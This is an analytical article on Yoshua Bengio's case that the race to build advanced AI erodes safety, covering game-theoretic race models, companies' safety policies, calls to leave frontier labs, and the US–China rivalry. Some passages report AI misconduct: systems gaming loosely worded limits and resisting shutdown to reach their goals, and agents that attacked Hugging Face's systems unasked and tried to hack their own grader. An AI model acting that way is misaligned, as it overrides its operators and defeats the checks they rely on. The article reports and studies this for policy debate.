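# Yoshua Bengio's argument that racing to build advanced AI erodes safety, and the replies to it

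## What does Bengio say is wrong with the race to build advanced AI?

Since 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has argued that companies and countries are making a catastrophe more likely by competing to build ever more capable AI. His research on artificial neural networks, programs that learn from data through layers of simple connected units, helped found deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and CBS News called him the most cited scientist alive in *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026). He founded Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks that some thirty countries take part in. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that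 researches safer designs for AI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at those tasks. A frontier AI company develops the most capable models of its time. Loss of control means AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Bengio thinks the development of AGI has become a race to the bottom, in which each party cuts safety to keep up, so all end up less safe than they would choose to be if they decided together.

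### The argument step by step

Pieced together from his essays, testimony and interviews, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can yet guarantee control of AI systems smarter than people.
2. Safety work costs time and money.
3. Whoever spends more on safety than their rivals risks falling behind them.
4. If control fails, the harm falls on everyone, including people who had no say.
5. So companies and governments that each follow their own interest will produce less safety than all of them would choose together.

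In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay of July 2024, Bengio says that nobody currently knows how to make AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend, though he allows that researchers may still find a way. He compares the difficulty to drafting a contract. A client cannot foresee every circumstance, so a contractor can keep to the letter of the contract and still defeat its purpose. Developers are in the client's position when they give the AI a main goal, G, and a rough description of what it must not do, S, probably in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach G under every reasonable reading of S, all goes well. If it can't, it has to search for a solution, and a powerful search tends to find readings of S that fit its wording but defeat its purpose. Even innocent instructions can lead a system to resist shutdown, because it can't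 reach its goal once it is switched off.

Specifying an AI's goal more carefully would not be enough. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain that the AI could still learn a goal that produces good behaviour throughout training and testing but diverges from the intended one in use. They also link this technical problem to the race, since a developer that is less cautious, for instance because it feels competitive pressure, runs a greater risk of an accident.

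Bengio is more tentative about cost. At a summit in Copenhagen in 2026, he said only that there was "a good chance" that stronger guardrails would be more expensive, and that companies might not add them unless someone forced them to, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI regulation*, a page on a site that collects executives' remarks. He is firmer about how competition affects the decision to bear such a cost. In a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours released as *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he compared the position of companies and countries to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected. For example, two companies might each want six more months to test a model, but each would expect to have more customers if it released early,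 whether or not its rival waited. Both would then release early and sell models they had tested less than they wanted to.

Bengio's claim that harm falls on everyone describes what economists call an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who took no part in it. In an invented example, a safety measure costs a company $1 billion and lowers by one in a thousand the chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The measure is worth $10 billion to the world. But the company can't lose more than it owns, say $500 billion, so the measure is worth only $0.5 billion to the company, less than it costs, and the company doesn't buy it. Bengio's own comparisons are with fossil fuel companies, which profit from sales while the whole world bears the change in climate, and with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. He mistakenly cites thalidomide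 as a case from before the US Food and Drug Administration existed, when in fact one of the agency's reviewers kept the drug off the American market. That history rather supports his view that AI developers should prove safety before they sell.

Neither comparison quite fits loss of control. An oil executive can expect to escape most of the harm his product does, but a developer who loses control of a superintelligence would be harmed along with everyone else, which ought to make him careful. Bengio answers that, with so much uncertain, a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough fix in time.

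Competition and externalities are separate problems. A monopolist would still spend too little on safety if outsiders bore most of the damage, and two rivals that bore all the damage themselves could still push each other to take more risk. So even if companies agreed to stop racing, they might still accept more risk than the public would. This gives Bengio a reason to want governments, and not only companies, to set the rules.

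### From the pause letter to the Security Council

In March 2023 Bengio signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". Bengio gave his own reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that less cautious players had gained a competitive advantage since ChatGPT, and he suspected that many people inside the companies were hoping for rules that would level the field. This was already the core of his argument, but at that point he worried mostly about what people would do with the models, and he said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He thought the letter was unlikely to persuade the companies.

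In May 2023, Bengio told the *Financial Times* that the race was becoming "a vicious circle" and that people risked losing control of more advanced AI within the decade, as Bove reported in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens* (2023). In July he made a fuller case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). He said he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now expected it to take between a few years and a couple of decades. The early end of that range frightened him because regulators and international bodies would probably need longer to respond. He also warned of an arms race among states as well as corporations, and wanted several laboratories to research defences against rogue AI under multilateral oversight, so that the research would not feed the race.

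Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy* in October, discusses motives. He wrote that the prize might be worth quadrillions of dollars, and that researchers like himself found it hard to accept that work they had thought of as good for humankind might do severe harm. Two months later, his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum, described how people might lose control of AI gradually. Organisations might hand over more and more decisions to AI because competitors who did so were faster and cheaper, and they might check less and less of what the AI decided because checking costs money. As I read it, competition alone could cause this loss of control, without a rogue machine or a reckless laboratory.

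In his July 2024 essay, Bengio makes the externality argument and separates the control problem, how to make an AI do what its makers intend, from the coordination problem, how to get many companies and countries to act on their common interest. If people could solve coordination perfectly, he argues, they would not strictly need to solve control, because they could all decline to run any experiment that might produce an uncontrollable AI. This distinction explains why he gives the race so much weight, since the unsolved control problem becomes an emergency only if someone goes ahead anyway.

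Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 to work on controlling AI from outside the race. LawZero (2025) says its non-profit structure insulates it from market and government pressures, and Nolan, in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* (2025), put its early funding at $30 million. Its main project is "Scientist AI", a system that estimates what is true and pursues no goals of its own. Today's language models learn to predict what a person would write next. A Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, with labels that separate "someone said this" from established facts such as mathematical proofs, and would look for the best explanation of why people say what they say. It would output probabilities, so as a guardrail on an ordinary AI agent it could estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance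 was too high. Bengio also wants scientists to use it for research, and by 2026 he believed he could extend the design to agents with the same safety guarantees. He told 80,000 Hours that it might even be more capable than current models. If so, companies would have a selfish reason to adopt it, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage. He says the leading companies overlook other approaches because they are so absorbed in small improvements to the current one. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold up in practice, or that the system would arrive in time to matter.

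In the same interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he now saw a technical path to avoiding loss of control, and so thought it more likely that a small group would use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. On that view, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could be a disaster if one company or government won the race to build it.

By September Bengio was again warning about losing control of AI. He told AFP, in an interview carried by BNN Bloomberg as *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), that the world needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. On 23 September, after a run of incidents in which companies' AI agents had acted against instructions, he spoke to the UN Security Council. He addressed most of the speech, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, to states, arguing that no country can contain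 the threat alone and that everyone loses the race. He also made a new argument, that the Council should not accept the companies' excuse that they are trapped.

### Are the companies trapped?

Earlier that year, Bengio said that even companies with well-meaning leaders race because "it's a question of survival", and that any that don't do what the others do will disappear. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* traces the remark to the Copenhagen summit, 1 minute 38 seconds into the recording. But he told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they wanted to.

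The two statements are more compatible than they first appear. Companies can be under strong pressure and still have a choice. In Copenhagen, Bengio was talking about the survival of a firm, and a firm's directors can decide to let it shrink. The leading companies also seem to have more freedom than the word "survival" suggests, since Bengio told 80,000 Hours that they have the money to try a different approach to building AI and mainly lack the focus. In Copenhagen he immediately added that the way out was for people to make rules together that apply to every company, which is also something people can choose to do.

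Still, if a company that slows down really does disappear, then by Bengio's own reasoning its slowing down achieves little, because the less careful companies carry on without it. "They can" is therefore a good answer to a company that disclaims responsibility, but it doesn't predict well what would happen if one company stopped. Bengio seems to know this, because he next told the Council that "we shouldn't count on it", and the rest of his speech is about what governments should require.

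### Too speculative, or too costly?

The best-known dissenter is LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. LeCun publicly disagreed with the pause letter and with a May 2023 statement in which Bengio, Hinton and several company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2026) also contrasts him with Bengio and Hinton, who grew steadily more worried after ChatGPT. In 2023 Bengio told the Senate that LeCun, too, expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades, so by his account they disagreed about the danger rather than the timing.

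Bengio's 2024 essay reviews the arguments he has heard for not worrying about advanced AI. Some people say that nobody can regulate a technology that does not exist yet. He replies that laws and treaties take years or decades, so waiting until AGI arrives would be too late. Others object that there is no quantitative model of the risk, or compare the concern to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss multiplied by a tiny probability can justify anything. Against the comparison with Pascal, he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, which is not tiny. He concedes that such figures are subjective and not enough on their own to decide policy.

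A survey of researchers' hunches is weak evidence that the true figure is 5%, and a critic can fairly say that Bengio has not shown the danger to be probable, though his argument does not depend on it. He argues that the people who are confident of safety cannot produce a method for controlling even current systems, and that when the possible loss is this large, the burden of proof falls on them. His reply leaves open how much caution a risk of unknown size justifies, since a call for caution is compatible with both a licensing office and a complete halt.

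The other objection is that if advanced AI would cure diseases and make people richer, slowing it down would let more people die and keep people poorer for longer. Bengio accepts that the benefits could be enormous, but says it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later to avoid the chance of everyone dying. He adds that many who argue for speed are very rich people and companies with a financial interest in it. That may be true, but it doesn't address the harm that delay would do to people who are ill.

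Rough arithmetic supports his argument better. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AGI would prevent every death on Earth from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to about 60 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths, counting only people now alive. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by that much. For that to happen, researchers would have to make real progress on control during the year, and the least careful developers would have to slow down along with the rest.

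## Does competition make AI companies less careful?

An invented example shows how rivalry could push two companies into risks that neither wants. Both are racing to build AGI, and winning is worth 100 to each. Each chooses to be Careful or Fast. If both are Careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 2%. If only one is Fast, it wins 90% of the time and the risk is 10%. If both are Fast, each still wins half the time, but the risk is 20%. A disaster destroys the prize, so for now we count that outcome as worth zero to both companies.

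If both firms are Careful, each can expect 49. If only one is Fast, it can expect 81 and its rival 9. If both are Fast, each can expect 40. A firm therefore does better by choosing Fast whether its rival is Careful (81 rather than 49) or Fast (40 rather than 9). So both choose Fast, and each can expect 40 instead of the 49 they could have expected if both had been Careful, with ten times the risk of disaster.

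But a firm that values disaster at zero minds it no more than losing the race. Suppose each firm counts disaster as a loss, L:

| | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is Careful** | 49 − 0.02L | 9 − 0.10L |
| **Firm is Fast** | 81 − 0.10L | 40 − 0.20L |

If its rival is Careful, a firm that goes Fast gains 32 and adds 8 percentage points of risk, which is worth it only if L is below 400. If its rival is Fast, it gains 31 and adds 10 points, which is worth it only if L is below 310. Between 310 and 400, the firms are in a game of chicken, where each prefers to go Fast only if the other is Careful. Above 400, Careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, so competition no longer pushes the firms to go Fast.

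So the trap depends on how bad and how likely the racers believe disaster to be. If both firms believed that every risk in the example was a tenth as large, the 400 would become 4,900. That gives some weight to Bengio's remark that developers easily convince themselves they will find a fix in time. The outcome also depends on whose AI can cause the disaster. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, if a losing company's AI can cause it too, the only stable outcome at high enough probabilities of disaster is for both companies to pause.

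### More rivals, more risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) extended this kind of reasoning to any number of teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

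If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's winning, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. With µ and e both at 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces the chance for two teams to zero.

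Disaster becomes more likely when teams have more information about capabilities. If all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but it takes only as much care over safety as its lead over the second team allows. With µ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. The finding about information weakens the case for companies publishing their progress, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

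Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at how firms split limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they can expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that this happens because a firm that stayed out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This problem is harder to see in the two-firm example, where each firm controls a large part of the total risk. With many firms, one that feared disaster could still find that its own restraint barely reduced the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes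 a similar "suicide region" and argues that well-designed legal liability could deter companies from releasing unsafe systems.

In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms it also makes AGI safer, because some of the resources go into safety. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. The model also implies that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project that encourages private firms to be careful. A firm that can credibly commit to going slower should also lead its rivals to slow down.

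Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much three AI companies would slow down under a common rule as they go from automating AI engineering to outdoing human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the rule, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk to the contest for the prize rather than to the externality, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. But he took the 18 months and the 75% from a forecasting group's worked example, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model therefore assumes that competition drives the pace, and its results are not evidence for that assumption.

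All these models also assume that safety work slows a company down, but it often improves the product, since customers will leave a company whose AI deletes their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend more on preventing many ordinary accidents while neglecting research into rare catastrophes. A company could then become more careful about ordinary accidents while also becoming more dangerous.

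### What the companies have done

People who work at the companies say the pressure is real. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Such people know how their rivals' releases affect their own plans. But they also have reasons to stress the pressure, because it excuses what they are doing and because, as Bueno de Mesquita points out, common rules would relieve them of it. A company can also feel unable to slow down without dropping any safeguards.

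Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, goes further and writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because they fear taking part in enormous harm if they carry on but expect less conscientious people to take their place if their companies stop. He adds that companies would risk antitrust liability if they agreed to hold back together. Benton saw one of the more safety-minded companies from the inside, so his account deserves weight, but he gives no example of a precaution that Anthropic gave up because of a rival.

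He does point to an incident at OpenAI. In 2026, hundreds of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work, and that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

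The immediate cause was the unsolved control problem. The agents did things their makers didn't want, which could have happened at a company with no rivals. Competition may have contributed if OpenAI contained or watched the agents less closely than it would have with more time, but Benton doesn't name any step the company skipped. The spread of such incidents is equally consistent with a shared pressure to hurry and with nobody knowing how to control agents reliably.

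The companies' written safety policies provide firmer evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which AI capabilities the company considers dangerous and what safeguards they need. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause about other developers may not last.

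Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Until then it had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic thinks a developer whose AI can automate AI research should make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse its AI development, and publish reports on the risks. It aims to follow the stricter recommendations if it is confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, confirms that some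 of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments, though Anthropic still promises protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

The best evidence for Bengio's claim is that Anthropic withdrew a safety promise and gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it also says this has not happened yet. So far competition has weakened a promise but has not led the company to remove a safeguard.

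Some of the companies' actions are evidence against Bengio's argument. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. By the end of September it had scrapped another model, Astra 6.1. Jasper Jackson, writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, thought this looked like the right decision but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. A company that always put speed first would not scrap a model, but OpenAI could still build the next one just as fast.

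Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. That exposes it to criticism but need not slow its research much. Amodei thinks limits on the pace of AI development itself need coordination across the industry. If companies generally behave this way, they will adopt safety measures on their own when doing so slows them little, and wait for an agreement before adopting those that would slow them more.

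### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks a careful company can turn some of the same forces towards safety, which he calls the race to the top. In his account, such a company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its example puts pressure on them to match its practices. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

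His main example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Hiring could plausibly reward caution, because good researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. If careful companies attract better staff, caution puts them at less of a disadvantage. In the two-firm example, though, a Careful firm wins only 10% of the time against a Fast one. With disaster valued at zero, the hiring advantage would have to raise that to about 46% before being Careful was always the better choice. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruitment. The practices that spread this way are likely to be ones that candidates can see and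 rivals can adopt without falling far behind. Anthropic's own change of policy suggests that it doesn't trust competition for staff to spread the most burdensome safeguards.

Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. He says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. But nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, so the record can't show whether Anthropic has made the race safer or just faster. By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must slow down.

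### Stay or leave?

In October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter in Transformer to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He also rejected each company's belief that it must win because only it would use AI morally, since he thought none of them was ready to build AI safely.

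Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic and described colleagues who accepted the race as unavoidable and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio wants such people to join efforts like LawZero, which he said had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He is openly recruiting for his own organisation. If his technical plan is sound, moving researchers there could help even if no company slowed down.

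The blogger Scott Alexander opposes making departures and unilateral stops the main strategy, which he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". His first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to pause together. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him insisting on this order. Alexander also wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which careful companies build as large a lead as they can, use it to make their most powerful AI safe, and release that AI just before less careful rivals catch up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, gives an economic reason to agree. Monitoring and delay cost money, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them.

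The case is stronger than it looks in the two-firm example, where a firm that switches to Careful against a Fast rival cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. Suppose the firms differ, so that when both are Fast the risk is 10% if the conscientious one wins and 30% if the reckless one does. The average is still 20%. If the conscientious firm holds back, the reckless one wins nine times out of ten, and the overall risk rises to about 27%. Holding back would lower the risk only if the reckless firm, facing less competition, slowed enough to cut its own risk below about 22%. Rivals do slow down somewhat in the Chicago and Gan models, so Alexander can't assume they would carry on as before, though Bengio would still have to show that they would slow enough.

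Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*, asking what would happen if everybody reasoned this way. Any company or country can believe that it is the good one and must get ahead of the bad ones, and if they all act on that belief, they all race. He considers Plan C much the same as openly nationalistic calls to win, though it sounds more thoughtful. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports his argument, since a team that thinks only it can be trusted has high enmity towards the others, and enmity makes every team cut safety. But his argument leaves open what a company should do if it really is more careful than its rivals and they refuse to stop.

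Plan C also has a practical weakness, because it relies on the leading company to stop when continuing would be most valuable and rivals are close behind. Anthropic's policy already makes the strictest safeguards depend on what competitors do, which gives little reason to expect any company to stop then.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, but notes that Alexander still supports a global pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle option in which one company would stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to safety and product work, and start again if nobody followed. Alexander thinks it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. Irving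 doubts it, because each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped. A company that paused temporarily would lose some of its lead, but it would learn how far the others were willing to slow down.

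## Would slowing down hand the lead to China or another rival?

Many people who would like OpenAI to slow down don't want the United States to, because they expect China would then take the lead. The race-to-win argument has far more political support when it is made about countries than when companies make it about each other.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out much of the case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence within the decade and thought it would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He wanted the United States to keep a healthy lead over China, partly so that it would have spare time to work on safety when the systems became most dangerous.

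Politicians were more interested in keeping the lead than in how to use the time it gave them. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic, in its statement on the same summit, asked for more urgency about both AI's risks and keeping democracies in the lead. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. In a passage that Anthropic quoted with approval, *Winning the Race* called keeping advanced computing power from adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The plan also backed research on understanding and controlling AI models, so it didn't treat safety only as a reason to slow down.

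The most developed version is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which imagines two futures. In one, Washington has stopped China from getting American chips and copying American models, and the best American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has put them to work faster in its economy, army and cyber forces. The most persuasive argument is that AI could remove a limit on how far dictators can repress people, since they have always needed large numbers of people to watch and police everyone else. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model finds software flaws and combines them into attacks without human help. The paper suggests that if a Chinese company had built it first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it.

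David Feith, a former National Security Council official, said much the same in June in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). He said the contest was over whether AI will serve governments that restrain power or governments that concentrate it.

Amodei wants to slow down and stay ahead. In November 2026 he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A month later he said he would support a verifiable global pause that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Without one, his September essay argues, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. He argues that if they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks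 that American companies are trying to prevent, and perhaps dominate democracies with AI-driven drones even if nothing went wrong.

All of this depends on the claims that a lead brings decisive power, that China won't stop, and that a lead gives the leader time for safety. Any of them could be true without the others. China might refuse to stop even if being a few months behind did it little harm, and the United States might have plenty of time for safety but use it for something else.

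### Bengio's four threats

Bengio shares the worry about autocracies. In his July 2024 essay, he wrote that democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies, that AI could help autocrats stay in power or even bring about an autocratic world government, and that the rivalry with China presents "a tragic dilemma". His main reply is that a superintelligence nobody controls would not be confined by borders, so it would no longer matter which political system people had preferred.

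He also points out that Beijing fears Washington in the same way and speeds up as a result. The race-to-win texts themselves contain some evidence for this. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by comparing China to an army still sharpening its swords while the enemy mounts a Gatling gun. When Amodei proposed pacing AI development in September 2026, he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). If fear drives part of China's effort, American acceleration produces some of the competition it is supposed to beat. It is hard to say how much, because China's leaders also want growth and military strength for their own sake.

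Bengio's other reply is that countries have enough money to fund both capability and safety if they start early. They do have the money, but some safety work takes time no matter how much anyone spends, and a developer who has to wait for the results is slowing down. Bengio seems to have anticipated this problem. He feared that if safe methods weren't ready when AGI arrived, governments would worry more about the familiar danger of an enemy's supremacy than about a loss of control that still sounded speculative.

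He made the argument more systematically in October 2024. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, distinguishes four threats:

- Adversaries could use advanced AI for cyberattacks or to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
- AI could damage democracy, for example through persuasion tailored to each voter.
- Whoever controls the first superintelligence could put themselves beyond the rule of law, at home or abroad.
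- People could lose control of the AI itself.

Bengio thinks that racing to reach AGI before adversaries addresses the threat from them but greatly increases the other three. Loss of control becomes more likely because an arms race makes developers careless. The rule of law suffers because the winner might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence, and could justify this by saying that an enemy would otherwise have done the same. He explains the effect on democracy least. Presumably he means that racing would put very persuasive systems into a few hands before there were safeguards against their use.

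Bengio largely accepts that a superintelligence would bring decisive power, and sees this as a reason not to race. He argues that modern democracy depends on no single person being able to defeat a majority who can communicate and organise. A superintelligence could end that, and an American who controlled one would be as free of restraint as a Chinese official who did. Race-to-win advocates reply that the United States has courts and elections. But these restrain people who need the cooperation of others, and Anthropic itself argues, when discussing repression, that AI could remove that need.

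Bengio writes in the paper that totalitarian regimes are bad at correcting their own mistakes and so might let a rogue superintelligence emerge by accident. This helps his opponents, because if he is right, letting an autocracy take the lead would make loss of control more likely.

### What each side has to show

Racing can be worthwhile even if it is dangerous, as long as it prevents more harm than it causes. It pays only if

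Racing to build advanced AI could make a rival less likely to dominate, but it could also make people more likely to lose control of the AI. Considering only these two risks, racing is justified if the fall in the chance of rival dominance, multiplied by the harm that dominance would cause, is greater than the rise in the chance of lost control, multiplied by the harm that losing control would cause.

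Suppose racing cuts the chance that China dominates by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of lost control by 5. Then racing pays only if lost control is less than four times as bad as Chinese dominance. Someone who thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad should refuse to race, and someone who thinks it would be twice as bad should race. These figures are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them:

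| Fall in chance of rival dominance | Rise in chance of lost control | Racing pays only if lost control is |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 points | less than 4 times as bad |
| 15 points | 5 points | less than 3 times as bad |
| 5 points | 5 points | less bad than rival dominance |
| 20 points | 1 point | less than 20 times as bad |
| 20 points | −2 points | any amount worse |

The 15-point row accounts for Bengio's worry that the winner could seize unchecked power. If racing kept China from dominating, but an American company or official seized the same power in a quarter of those cases, a benefit of 20 points would shrink to 15. The bottom row shows a case close to what Amodei believes, in which Chinese developers are so much more careless that keeping them behind lowers both risks.

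Bengio argues that everyone loses if control of AI fails. That harm would be very large, but it is a reason not to race only if racing makes it more likely. He therefore has to show that an American slowdown would lower the total risk to the world, including the risk from China. His opponents have to show that a slowdown would let China overtake the US and that China could use its lead to dominate.

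There is little direct evidence on how much racing adds to the risk of losing control of AI. Bengio cites AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk, but these cover the total risk, not the share that comes from racing. Estimates of that share from formal models of races depend on assumptions about how strongly competition speeds up development.

The evidence that Chinese developers are careless is stronger, though it mostly concerns misuse. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a US government testing centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That is a serious failing, especially in models that anyone can download and modify. But it doesn't show whose AI is more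 likely to escape its operators' control, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from an American company, OpenAI.

How much power a lead brings is also uncertain. Mythos Preview is the best example so far of a lead bringing power, because a hostile government that had the model first could have done real damage. But the same model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, so some of the attacker's advantage disappears once defenders get access.

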